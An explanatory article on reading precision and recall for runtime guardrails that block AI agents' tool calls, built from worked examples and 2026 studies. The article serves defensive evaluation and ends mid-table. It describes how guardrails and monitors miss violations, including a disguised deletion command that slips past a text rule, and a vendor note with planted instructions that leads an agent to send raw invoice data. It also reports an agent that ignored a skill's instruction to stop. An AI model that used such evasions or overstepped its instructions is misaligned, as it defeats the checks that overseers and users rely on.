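# Precision without recall: how to read blocking results for runtime guardrails on LLM agents

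## What does a runtime guardrail decide, and how is each decision scored?

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while an AI agent works and can stop a proposed action before it takes effect. Developers put guardrails around agents that can delete files, move money or change live servers, where mistakes may be impossible to undo. To test a guardrail, researchers run it on a set of harmful and harmless actions and count how many of its decisions are correct. They can count in several ways, and the choice matters because a guardrail can block only harmful actions and still let most of them through.

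An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, that uses other software to work through a task rather than only replying with text. For example, an agent asked to clean up old code branches looks them up, picks some and tries to delete them, reading the result of each step before it chooses the next. One whole attempt at a task is a run, which papers also call a trajectory or an episode.

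The model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a piece of software and the inputs to give it. The call might run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), make a payment or delete a file. Microsoft's developer tutorial *Use the functions tool* describes how the model returns the call, the developer's code runs it, and the output goes back to the model. The developer's code therefore always receives the call before running it, and the guardrail acts at that point.

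*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such call. A user asks a coding agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes a deletion that includes another user's files. The guardrail can allow the call, which deletes the files, or block it, which sends the agent a notice and lets it try something else or go back to the user. Here it allowed the call. Some guardrails can also warn the agent or ask a person for approval, but the basic decision is whether to allow or block the call.

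An agent normally keeps running after a block. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the guardrail is called auto mode, and the software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where auto mode stopped the agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen another mode. Auto mode replaces manual approval by users, who had been approving 97% of requests.

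### Written rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

The simplest guardrails are written rules. A developer lists what the agent may not do, and a program checks each call against the list. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a script that blocks any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking. Rules can also be far more elaborate. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On one benchmark, none of the 1,702 calls that the guardrail blocked ran. Without it, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the actions that the policy's writers thought to include. *AgentTrust* (2026) raises the same limitation for commercial pattern-matching rules, whose coverage depends on the policy that the user supplies.

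Developers build a trained classifier by collecting actions or texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and training a model, usually a small one, to reproduce the labels. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts text into categories of harmful content. *AgentTrust* criticises its use on agents because its verdict on a command to wipe a disk depends on the words around the command, not on whether the deletion can be reversed. Newer classifiers learn from agents' actions instead. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one in *DreamGuard* that keeps a running summary of the run, computes a risk score for each proposed action and blocks the action when the score passes a threshold. It takes about 25 milliseconds per call. Classifiers err in both directions. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed all 575 mistakes that its classifier made on fixed test sets and found that it had flagged 307 harmless cases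 as unsafe and passed 268 unsafe cases as harmless. In 47 of those 268 cases, the risk had spread over several steps.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training, only written instructions for deciding whether an action is a violation. The judge in *OSGuard* (2026), for agents that operate a computer through its screen, receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Code's auto mode also uses an LLM judge, although Anthropic calls it a "classifier". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge's prompt contains more than twenty default rules in plain language. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the developers remove the agent's explanations so that these cannot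 sway the judge towards approval. An LLM judge can compare an action with what the user asked for, which a search for `rm -rf` cannot do, but it can get the comparison wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but mistaken an earlier remark by the user for consent.

Many working guardrails are chains of these. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), fixed rules come first and take about 0.1 milliseconds. Except for a few tools known to be safe, whatever the rules let through goes to a small model trained on 273 labelled examples, which takes about 800 milliseconds. Some checks in a chain can contribute much more than others. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) switched on the parts of their guardrail one at a time. Checks in ordinary code, which covered message routes, formats and declared capabilities, lowered the share of successful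 attacks from 27.1% to 26.4%. Prompted-model checks on the individual agents lowered it to 7.8%. Readers therefore need to find out whether a published figure for "the guardrail" describes the whole chain or a single check.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the guardrail is made of, scoring works the same way. Each case needs a reference label, a verdict on whether the guardrail should have blocked it, which may come from a person, a rule, a model or the outcome. A violation is an action or run that the reference labels say should have been blocked. Two possible decisions and two possible labels give four outcomes:

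| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Guardrail blocks** | Right block (true positive, TP) | Wrong block (false positive, FP) |
| **Guardrail allows** | Miss (false negative, FN) | Right pass (true negative, TN) |

The terms in brackets come from statistics, where a "positive" result means only that a test detected what it checks for, as with a positive test for a disease. A guardrail checks for violations, so violations are the positive class. *FAVA* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, likewise defines the positive class as actions the system "should block".

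Now take an agent, or a company's whole fleet of agents, that proposes 1,000 calls. Fifty of them are violations, which makes the base rate (the share of violations among all the cases judged) 5%. The guardrail blocks 10 calls, and all 10 are violations. That gives 10 right blocks, no wrong blocks, 40 misses and 950 right passes. All the usual measures come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
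| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 10 / 10 = 100% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0 / 950 = 0% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 960 / 1,000 = 96% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 20 / 60 = 33% |

Precision is the share of blocks that stopped a real violation. At 100%, an operator can trust every block, and no user has lost work to a false alarm. But precision doesn't count misses, so it would still be 100% if the guardrail had missed 4 violations or 400 instead of 40. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, cautions in its definition of precision that a guardrail can score high by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

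To judge the remaining risk, the operator needs recall, the share of violations that the guardrail blocked. Here the guardrail blocked one in five, and the other 40 violations went ahead. The miss rate is one minus recall, so it gives the same information. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a paper on judging the safety of agents' behaviour, notes that evaluators who care about safety usually prioritise recall.

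The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the guardrail blocked, and it measures friction. The rate here was 0%, so all of the agent's legitimate work went through. This rate is easy to confuse with precision because wrong blocks worsen both, but it is a share of harmless actions, while precision is a share of blocks. If the guardrail had also blocked ten of the 950 harmless calls, the false positive rate would have risen to about 1%, while precision would have fallen to 50% because half of the 20 blocks would have been wrong.

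Accuracy is the share of all decisions, to block or to allow, that match the reference labels. Of the 960 correct decisions behind the 96% accuracy, 950 were harmless calls that the guardrail allowed, so a guardrail that never blocked anything would have scored 95%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found the same effect when they asked seven models to forecast whether an agent's actions would turn out to be risky. Accuracy could stay fairly high while the models missed many of the risky cases.

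F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. For values of 100% and 20%, the ordinary average is 60% and F1 is 33%. An operator who sees only an F1 of 33% knows something is wrong but cannot tell whether the guardrail misses too much or blocks too much. F1 does not include right passes.

The example is simplified but realistic. Lin and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, and scored whole runs instead of single calls. The classifier flagged none of the safe runs and 16.3% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 28%. They don't report precision in their main results, but it must be 100% because the classifier flagged no safe runs. Combining 100% precision with 16.3% recall gives the reported F1 of 28%.

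In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's guardrail judged 76 actions on development and operations tasks, of which 24 went beyond what the user had authorised. It blocked 11 of the 24, missed 13, wrongly blocked 19 authorised actions and let 33 through. That gives a precision of 37%, recall of 46%, accuracy of 58% and F1 of 41%. This guardrail has much lower precision and accuracy than the imaginary one, but it stopped more than twice the share of violations. Neither does well. The imaginary guardrail hardly ever acts, while the real one blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

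### Other names, and "safe" as the positive class

Papers do not always use the standard names, but this is harmless once the reader has found the definitions. Lin and colleagues call recall the "safety rate", *FAVA* calls accuracy the "Decision Compliance Rate", and Yang and colleagues call the false positive rate the "false-block rate".

A change of positive class causes more confusion, because the metrics keep their names but change their meanings. Some papers count "safe" as the positive verdict. One is *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which studies systems that learn to act from recorded data, not LLM agents. One component classifies each action as feasible (safe) or infeasible. Its false positives are unsafe steps that it passed as safe, which would be misses for a guardrail. Its precision is the share of "safe"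 verdicts that were correct, so it doesn't measure how far a block can be trusted.

The same 1,000 calls show how much hangs on this. With "safe" as the positive class, the 950 right passes become the true positives and the 40 misses become the false positives:

| Measure | Violations positive | "Safe" positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 100% | 96% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 80% |
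| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| F1 | 33% | 98% |

The guardrail's decisions are the same under either convention, but only accuracy keeps the same value, because it treats the two classes alike. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to check what it counts as a false positive. If that is a harmless action that the guardrail blocked, violations are the positive class. If it is a dangerous action that the guardrail allowed, safe actions are the positive class, so the paper's recall is the share of safe actions allowed and its false positive rate is the miss rate.

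## How can every block be right while most violations pass?

Precision doesn't count missed violations, so a guardrail can reach 100% precision by blocking only the obvious ones. If it blocked only the exact command that wipes a disk, its blocks would almost never be wrong, but nearly every other violation would go ahead.

Few developers build a guardrail that narrow on purpose. Some end up close to it by requiring too much certainty before the guardrail blocks an action. Others give it too little information to distinguish a violation from ordinary work.

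### A high threshold

Where a guardrail blocks actions whose risk score reaches a threshold, blatant violations score high and routine actions score low, but in between the two overlap. Suppose that a guardrail scores the 1,000 calls of the earlier example, 50 of them violations, from 0 to 1. Its results might look like this:

| Threshold | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Misses | Precision | Recall |
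| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 100 | 5 | 31% | 90% |

The scores are the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, because the guardrail still blocks everything it blocked before. Precision usually falls, because the added cases are less clear. An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no numeric threshold, but telling it to block only when harm is certain has much the same effect as setting a high one.

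Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for any fixed information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false positive rate. Combining judges that use the same information cannot lower that minimum, but better information can. An operator who wants fewer misses from a well-tuned guardrail must therefore accept more wrong blocks or give the guardrail more information. Ray's result holds for a single decision, and the calculation becomes more complicated once a block changes what the agent tries next.

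### Lists of known cases

A written rule can miss even an action it lists if the command is disguised. The script that blocks `rm -rf` will pass `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which deletes the same files but first stores the command's name in a variable. *AgentTrust* uses this example to show how easily disguises defeat text matching. Its own guardrail rewrites such commands into plain form before applying its rules.

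Unfamiliar subject matter can cause a guardrail to miss as many violations as disguise does. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the 174 text-pattern rules of AgentTrust, which Yang also developed, on 560 actions labelled in the reference data as ones to block. The rules missed 6.2% of the violations in the collection used to tune them, and 6.1% in another whose failures had already prompted new rules. They missed 46 of 87 violations (52.9%) in a further collection, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas that the default rules do not target, even though nobody was adapting the attacks to evade them.

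Language models have a similar weakness with unfamiliar kinds of violation. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a judge of agents' tool calls. GPT-4o caught 96% of harmful calls when the user openly asked for something malicious, but only 60% under prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Precision, inferred from the published F1 scores, fell much less, from 76% to 66%.

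### Violations spread over several calls

Some violations contain no forbidden step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent later proposes to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the filename looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

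The same study measured how much that memory matters. Its guardrail keeps a record of earlier steps and of which files came from which data. The study tested it on 80 proposed actions that were violations only in light of earlier steps, and on 120 harmless ones. With its full record, the guardrail caught 69 of the 80 violations and raised 5 false alarms. Without the memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 and raised 3. Recall fell from 86% to 20%, while precision fell only from 93% to 84%. An operator watching the alerts would have noticed little except that there were fewer of them. In full runs under attack, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 runs with the complete guardrail and in 31 of 120 without the memory.

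### Actions and facts out of sight

An agent can also do many things inside one call by running a script. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that checks the whole run so far against written policies. In one violation it missed, an agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which created an archive without encryption and immediately deleted the source file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps. Both steps took place inside the script, so VIGIL's record showed only a single call.

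A guardrail that checks the call but not its details also misses violations. When Li and colleagues removed the part of VIGIL that works out which files, paths and other values a command refers to, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, while precision fell less, from 89.6% to 78.0%.

Some violations depend on a fact that does not appear in the run. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) collects cases in which the user had approved the action and nothing looked wrong, but the action broke company policy because of information the agent could not see. For example, an agent might email data to a client whose contract, stored in another system, forbids the client from receiving it. A guardrail that sees only what the agent sees has no sound basis for blocking that email, whatever threshold its developers set.

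### A second stage that can only overturn blocks

Developers often reduce false alarms by adding a second check that reviews the blocks proposed by the first. Claude Code's auto mode has such a second stage. This stage improves precision, but it cannot catch violations that the first stage allowed.

Suppose the first stage flags 60 of the 1,000 calls, 40 of them violations and 20 harmless. Precision is 67% and recall is 80%. The second stage clears 18 of the harmless calls and, by mistake, 5 of the violations. That leaves 37 blocks, 35 of them correct, so precision rises to 95% and recall drops to 70%. Even a perfect second stage could not have raised recall above 80%, because the other 10 violations never reached it.

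A second stage can have this ceiling even when it can block calls. In AgentTrust, the optional LLM judge receives only calls that the rules have marked for review or given a warning, and the system takes the more severe verdict. The judge can therefore turn a warning into a block, but it can't catch a violation that the rules have allowed. The chain in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* sends most of what its rules allow to a model, so the model can catch violations that the rules miss.

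These causes often occur together. Failure to recognise malicious intent caused the largest share, 19.8%, of the 268 misses that *StepGuard* analysed. Misunderstanding tools and misjudging permissions or privacy limits each caused as many misses as the multi-step risks mentioned earlier.

### Two guardrails built on the same model

*OSGuard*, released in June 2026, compares a cautious guardrail with a less cautious one. One is a prompted LLM judge, and the other is DeAction, which other researchers designed to detect and correct actions that stray from the user's task. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Of the paper's 324 proposed actions, human annotators labelled 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe.

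On unsafe actions, DeAction had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.21, while the prompted judge had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.48. DeAction labelled about 33 actions unsafe, about 27 of them correctly. The judge labelled about 80 unsafe, about 61 of them correctly. A buyer who looked only at precision would choose DeAction, even though it recognised fewer than half as many unsafe actions as the judge.

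However, the recall of 0.21 measures how often DeAction gave unsafe actions the right label, so it understates how many it blocked. Both guardrails also block actions that they label "unrelated", and DeAction gave that label to more than half of the unsafe actions. The other published figures imply that DeAction let through about 25 to 31 of the 128 unsafe actions, against at most about 19 for the prompted judge. DeAction therefore stopped at least three-quarters of the unsafe actions, and it wrongly blocked about 8 of the 80 allowed actions, against 24 for the judge.

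The benchmark also has 45 complete tasks in which the obvious way to finish does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to save a document as a PDF under the same name, but a different PDF already has that name. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 17 of the 45 tasks unsafely. With the guardrail that did best on single actions, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it finished 15 unsafely. That guardrail had a precision of 0.84 on unsafe actions and a recall of about 0.69, calculated from its F1. Its accuracy was 80% on the whole test set but 50% on actions from tasks like these, where the danger depends on what is already on the computer.

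### Four guardrails on the same runs

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other systems on 152 recorded runs. The agents used "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that often include rules in plain language. The agent broke a rule in 72 runs and did not in the other 80. The first system, AgentSpec, applies a rule when the agent proposes the action that triggers it. The second, Progent, turns a policy into a list of permitted calls and blocks everything else. The third was an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run.

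| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 73.9% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46.0% | 55.6% |

The LLM judge's precision is one percentage point higher than VIGIL's, but the judge missed 24 violating runs, compared with 3 for VIGIL. With Progent, developers list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. The policies seldom included every safe command, so Progent flagged more than half of the harmless runs, and it still missed 32 violating ones.

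AgentSpec missed more than half of the violations because many depended on the order of several calls or on what had happened to a file earlier. The researchers also tested it on two benchmarks where most violations are visible in a single call. Its recall was 96.7% on AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, and 93.1% on SafeAgentBench, which tests agents that plan physical tasks. Its precision on SafeAgentBench was 99.1%. AgentSpec's recall is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the violations in the test.

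VIGIL's developers produced all these figures, and they also translated the policies into the rule languages of AgentSpec and Progent. They kept a violating run only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible calls from the record. That selection favours a system that works from the record, and it probably removed many violations of the kind hidden in `secure_archive.py`. VIGIL's lead could well be smaller on an independent test. The gap between AgentSpec's results is easier to believe because it follows from the design, in which a rule checks one pending action and cannot use evidence from elsewhere in the run.

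### When a narrow guardrail is worth having

A precise guardrail with low recall can still be useful as one layer among several, because it rarely interrupts legitimate work. If any layer can block an action, a violation gets through only when every layer misses it. Wrong blocks also add up across layers, which is a good reason to prefer precise layers.

Adding a layer helps only if it catches violations that the other layers miss. Two layers that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same violations.

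Yang tested this on the 560 violations described earlier. The written rules missed 13.4% and one LLM judge missed 10.5%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same violation 1.4% of the time. Both missed 1.3%, or 7 violations. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 violations. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The rules and the judge counted as 2.1 independent layers, and the two judges counted as 1.3. Using judges from different companies did not help much.

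A layer's own precision and recall don't show what it catches that the existing layers miss, which is what an operator needs to know. Yang took every combination of three judges out of four and checked how many of the violations that all three failed to stop would be caught by another layer. There were 19 to 32 of these violations per combination, counting a request for human review as a failure to stop the action. The written rules caught almost nine in ten. A much cruder list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of violations when used alone, caught two or three per combination. (If a request for review counts as a catch, the list added two for one combination and none for the others.) A new set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the judges had missed.

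Yang's results are encouraging for combining rules with a judge, but they do not establish that the two fail independently. The test found no link between their misses, but it had too little data to rule one out. The developer of the rules also ran the test, using collections from the same project. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On these scripts, the overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was about midway between the level expected by chance and complete overlap.

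*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether the layers around agents fail independently enough for stacking them to give real assurance. A whole generation of guardrails may share some blind spots. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) sorted published designs by what each can observe and modelled six resulting profiles, but did not run the guardrails themselves. None of the designs compares two runs carried out for the same purpose, and all six profiles missed the same class of violation, so stacking all six would still miss it.

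## Why is precision often reported when recall is not?

Precision takes much less work to measure than recall. In the 1,000-call example, a reviewer can calculate precision by reading the 10 calls that the guardrail blocked. To calculate recall, the reviewer also has to find the violations among the 990 calls it allowed. There are 40, about one in every 25, and the reviewer can be sure of that number only by reading all 990 calls.

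Blocks are also easier to notice than missed violations. The guardrail logs each block, and a user whose work is interrupted may complain. A missed violation looks like any other allowed call in the log until somebody notices the damage.

Besides running their benchmark, Li and colleagues field-tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used real skills, including some published by NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations, a precision of 77%. In one confirmed case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The agent's version check did not return the required result, but the agent continued.

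The paper reports no labels for the other 172 runs, so readers can't calculate recall for the field test. If none of those runs contained a violation, recall was 100%. If one in ten did, VIGIL missed 17 violations and its recall was 67%. If one in five did, it missed 34 and its recall was 50%. The reported recall of 95.8% comes only from the 152 benchmark runs, which the researchers had labelled in full. A reader could easily miss this, because the paper's list of contributions mentions both sets of runs in the sentence that gives the recall. The field test was meant to find real defects and report them to the companies, and it did. But the team had labelled 152 runs by hand, and labelling a random 50 of the 172 would have added little work.

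Developers can avoid the problem by building a test set in which they already know where the violations are. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Guardrail* for a guardrail at Uber that checks messages to and from customer-facing agents. Their first version, an LLM judge with only a general description of the agent, had 95.3% precision and 75.0% recall. After they gave the judge a list of permitted requests and revised the list once, precision rose to 96.3% and recall to 95.3%. But a test set contains only the violations its builders thought of, so an operator who wants to know recall on live traffic still has to look through allowed actions.

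### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this partial verification. Doctors recommend a biopsy to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a threshold and seldom to men below it, so they rarely learn how many of the low results were wrong. If researchers then calculate the test's accuracy from the biopsied men alone, the result suffers from partial verification bias. (Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". Their "specificity" is one minus the false positive rate.)

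Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors had biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so most of the missed cancers were never counted. The usual remedy, the Begg-Greenes correction, applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans gives 67 detected cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans gives 50 missed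 ones. Recall falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the false positive rate falls from 42% to 9%. Precision stays at 67% because it depends only on the patients with abnormal scans.

The correction assumes that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group. If doctors had biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, one-eighth would be too high a rate for the other 360. Guardrail operators have the same problem if they review allowed actions only after an incident. Violations are far more common among those actions than among the rest, so the operators cannot apply their violation rate to the rest.

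*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in simulations of algorithms that search health records for a disease. Reviewers checked every record that the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest. An analysis that ignored the difference in sampling overstated recall by 13 percentage points on average and the false positive rate by 38, but did not affect precision. Weighting each reviewed record by the number of records it represented reduced the error in recall to about half a point on average.

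A related mistake is to check positive and negative results by different standards. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the lack of later evidence of a clot in place of the test. According to the review, checking positive results better than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A company makes a similar mistake if it has experts review every blocked action but counts an allowed action as harmless unless someone complains.

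### Estimating recall from a sample of allowed actions

An operator can estimate recall without reading every allowed action. The method is to draw a random sample of them, count the violations and scale up:

estimated misses = allowed actions × (violations found / allowed actions reviewed)

estimated recall = right blocks / (right blocks + estimated misses)

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 of the 990 allowed calls and finds 8 violations, or 4%. At that rate, the guardrail missed about 40 violations (990 × 0.04). It correctly blocked 10 calls, so its estimated recall is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

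Another 200 calls might have contained 5 violations or 12. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% range of 2.0% to 7.7% for the share of violations among allowed calls. That range corresponds to between 20 and 76 misses and a recall between 12% and 33%. The recall range is wide, but even at 33% the guardrail misses most violations. Doubling the sample to 400 calls and finding 16 violations would narrow the recall range only to about 14% to 29%.

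Tang and colleagues could compare such estimates with the true recall in a breast cancer study because reviewers had read every patient's records. Of 2,503 patients, 108 had a recurrence within three years, and the algorithm detected 63% of those. The researchers then simulated reviewing only 125 of the patients whom the algorithm had not flagged, and repeated this with 500 samples. The average estimate was 66%, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%. Recurrences were about as common in that study as violations are in the 1,000-call example. A single estimate from a sample of that size is therefore not very informative without its range.

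Small samples also tend to make recall look higher than it is. If the reviewer read only 20 of the 990 allowed calls, there would be a 43% chance of finding no violations, and the formula would then give a recall of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of this in document searches for lawsuits, where a party must hand over everything relevant. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%. Webber also notes that this gives people who evaluate their own system a bad incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to include a miss.

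Medical researchers have made this mistake. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no missed cases among the patients who had the reference examination. One missed case in that group would have lowered the figure to 70%.

### A weighted sample in practice

A reviewer can also sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as the calculation weights each case correctly. Yan (2026) used this method in August 2026 in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*. The study collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, in which developers write plain-language instructions for Claude Code, and measured how many of the security rules in them had a matching built-in control. An LLM first decided which lines were security rules. The figures below measure how well that LLM classified text, but an operator could score a guardrail the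 same way.

The classifier sorted 4,661 lines into three groups, and two security practitioners labelled 60 lines from each without seeing its answers:

| Classifier's verdict | Lines | Labelled | Lines that each label stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.2 |
| Security rule, no matching control | 726 | 60 | 12.1 |
| Security rule, matching control | 144 | 60 | 2.4 |

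The classifier identified security rules with a precision of 0.894 (95% range 0.816 to 0.958) and a recall of 0.672 (95% range 0.523 to 0.867). The range for recall is more than twice as wide, even though the practitioners labelled 180 lines in all, because every miss in the sample came from the first group, where each labelled line represents 63 lines. Judging by the published figures, the practitioners found only six security rules in that group. A seventh would have lowered recall to about 0.64, and one fewer would have raised it to about 0.71.

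The weights make a large difference. Without them, six misses against more than 100 correctly identified rules would have given a recall of about 95%.

Even the weighted figure covers only the lines that reached the classifier. An earlier word search had selected those lines because they contained words such as "must" and "never". To test the search, one practitioner read 50 whole files and found 95 security rules, of which the search had picked up 63, or 66%. If the classifier does equally well on all the rules it receives, the two steps together find about 45% of the security rules in the files. A sample of a guardrail's allowed calls has a similar limit, because it can't reveal violations that were never logged as calls.

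Sampling mostly from allowed actions with high risk scores may save little effort. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this method that used a small first sample to decide whether to concentrate on higher-risk records. It reduced the typical error by about 4% in simulations where the score predicted the misses well, and it gave no consistent benefit on the breast cancer records. The gain may be even smaller for a guardrail whose worst misses are actions it confidently scored as safe, so some of the sample should always come from actions with low scores.

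### When the reviewer finds no errors

Reviewers who check a handful of blocks often find that all of them were right. Precision is exactly 100% for those blocks, but the result is a much weaker forecast of how often future blocks will be right.

Suppose that each block has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that *k* blocks are all right is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*^*k*. The lower limit for *p* at 95% confidence is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance. Solving *p*^*k* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*k*):

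| Blocks reviewed, all right | True precision could be as low as |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |

The guardrail in the 1,000-call example made 10 blocks, so the evidence is consistent with one block in four being wrong. The error rate could be even higher if the blocks aren't independent. If an agent tried the same forbidden command ten times in a row, the reviewer would learn little more from the ten blocks than from one.

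By the same formula, a guardrail that blocks none of *k* harmless actions could still have a true false positive rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). For the 950 harmless calls in the example, that is 0.3%, so there is much stronger evidence that the guardrail rarely interrupts legitimate work than there is for its precision.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a real example of both. It tests monitors that look for signs of trouble in the internal activity of an agent's model. At the strictest setting, one monitor raised no false alarms in 75 harmless cases, and the paper gives an upper limit of 4.8% for its false positive rate. (The formula above gives 3.9% because it uses 0.05, while the paper's two-sided range uses 0.025.) That monitor also detected only 2 of the 38 cases it should have caught. Its precision of 100% was therefore based on two alarms, which is compatible with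 a true precision of 22%. The paper treats 38 cases as too few for choosing a monitor.

A review that finds no misses gives even less assurance about recall, because there are so many allowed actions. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 calls had read 200 of the 990 allowed calls and found no violations. As many as 1.5% of the allowed calls could still be violations, which is about 15 misses. With only 10 correct blocks, recall could then be as low as 40%. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 90%, the reviewer would have to read about 770 of the allowed calls without finding a violation.

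*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents doing security work stay within the limits they were given, reports a recall of 100% based on this kind of evidence. Its LLM judge reads finished runs and does not block anything. Among runs where the agent had not submitted the secret code that would prove a violation, the judge flagged 331 and cleared 882. An expert checked 50 from each group and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the cleared ones. By the zero-error formula, about 50 of the 882 cleared runs could still be violations. If 72% of the 331 flags were right, as in the sample, the judge caught about 238 violations, and its true recall could be as low as 83%.

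## What do accuracy and F1 say about a guardrail that blocks?

When violations are rare, accuracy depends mostly on what a guardrail does with harmless actions. It is the sum of two parts:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

At a base rate of 5%, recall can add at most 5 percentage points to accuracy, which happens when the guardrail catches every violation.

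Compare the guardrail in the 1,000-call example, which blocked 10 calls, with one that blocks 60 of the same calls and is right about 40:

| | 10-block guardrail | 60-block guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong blocks | 0 | 20 |
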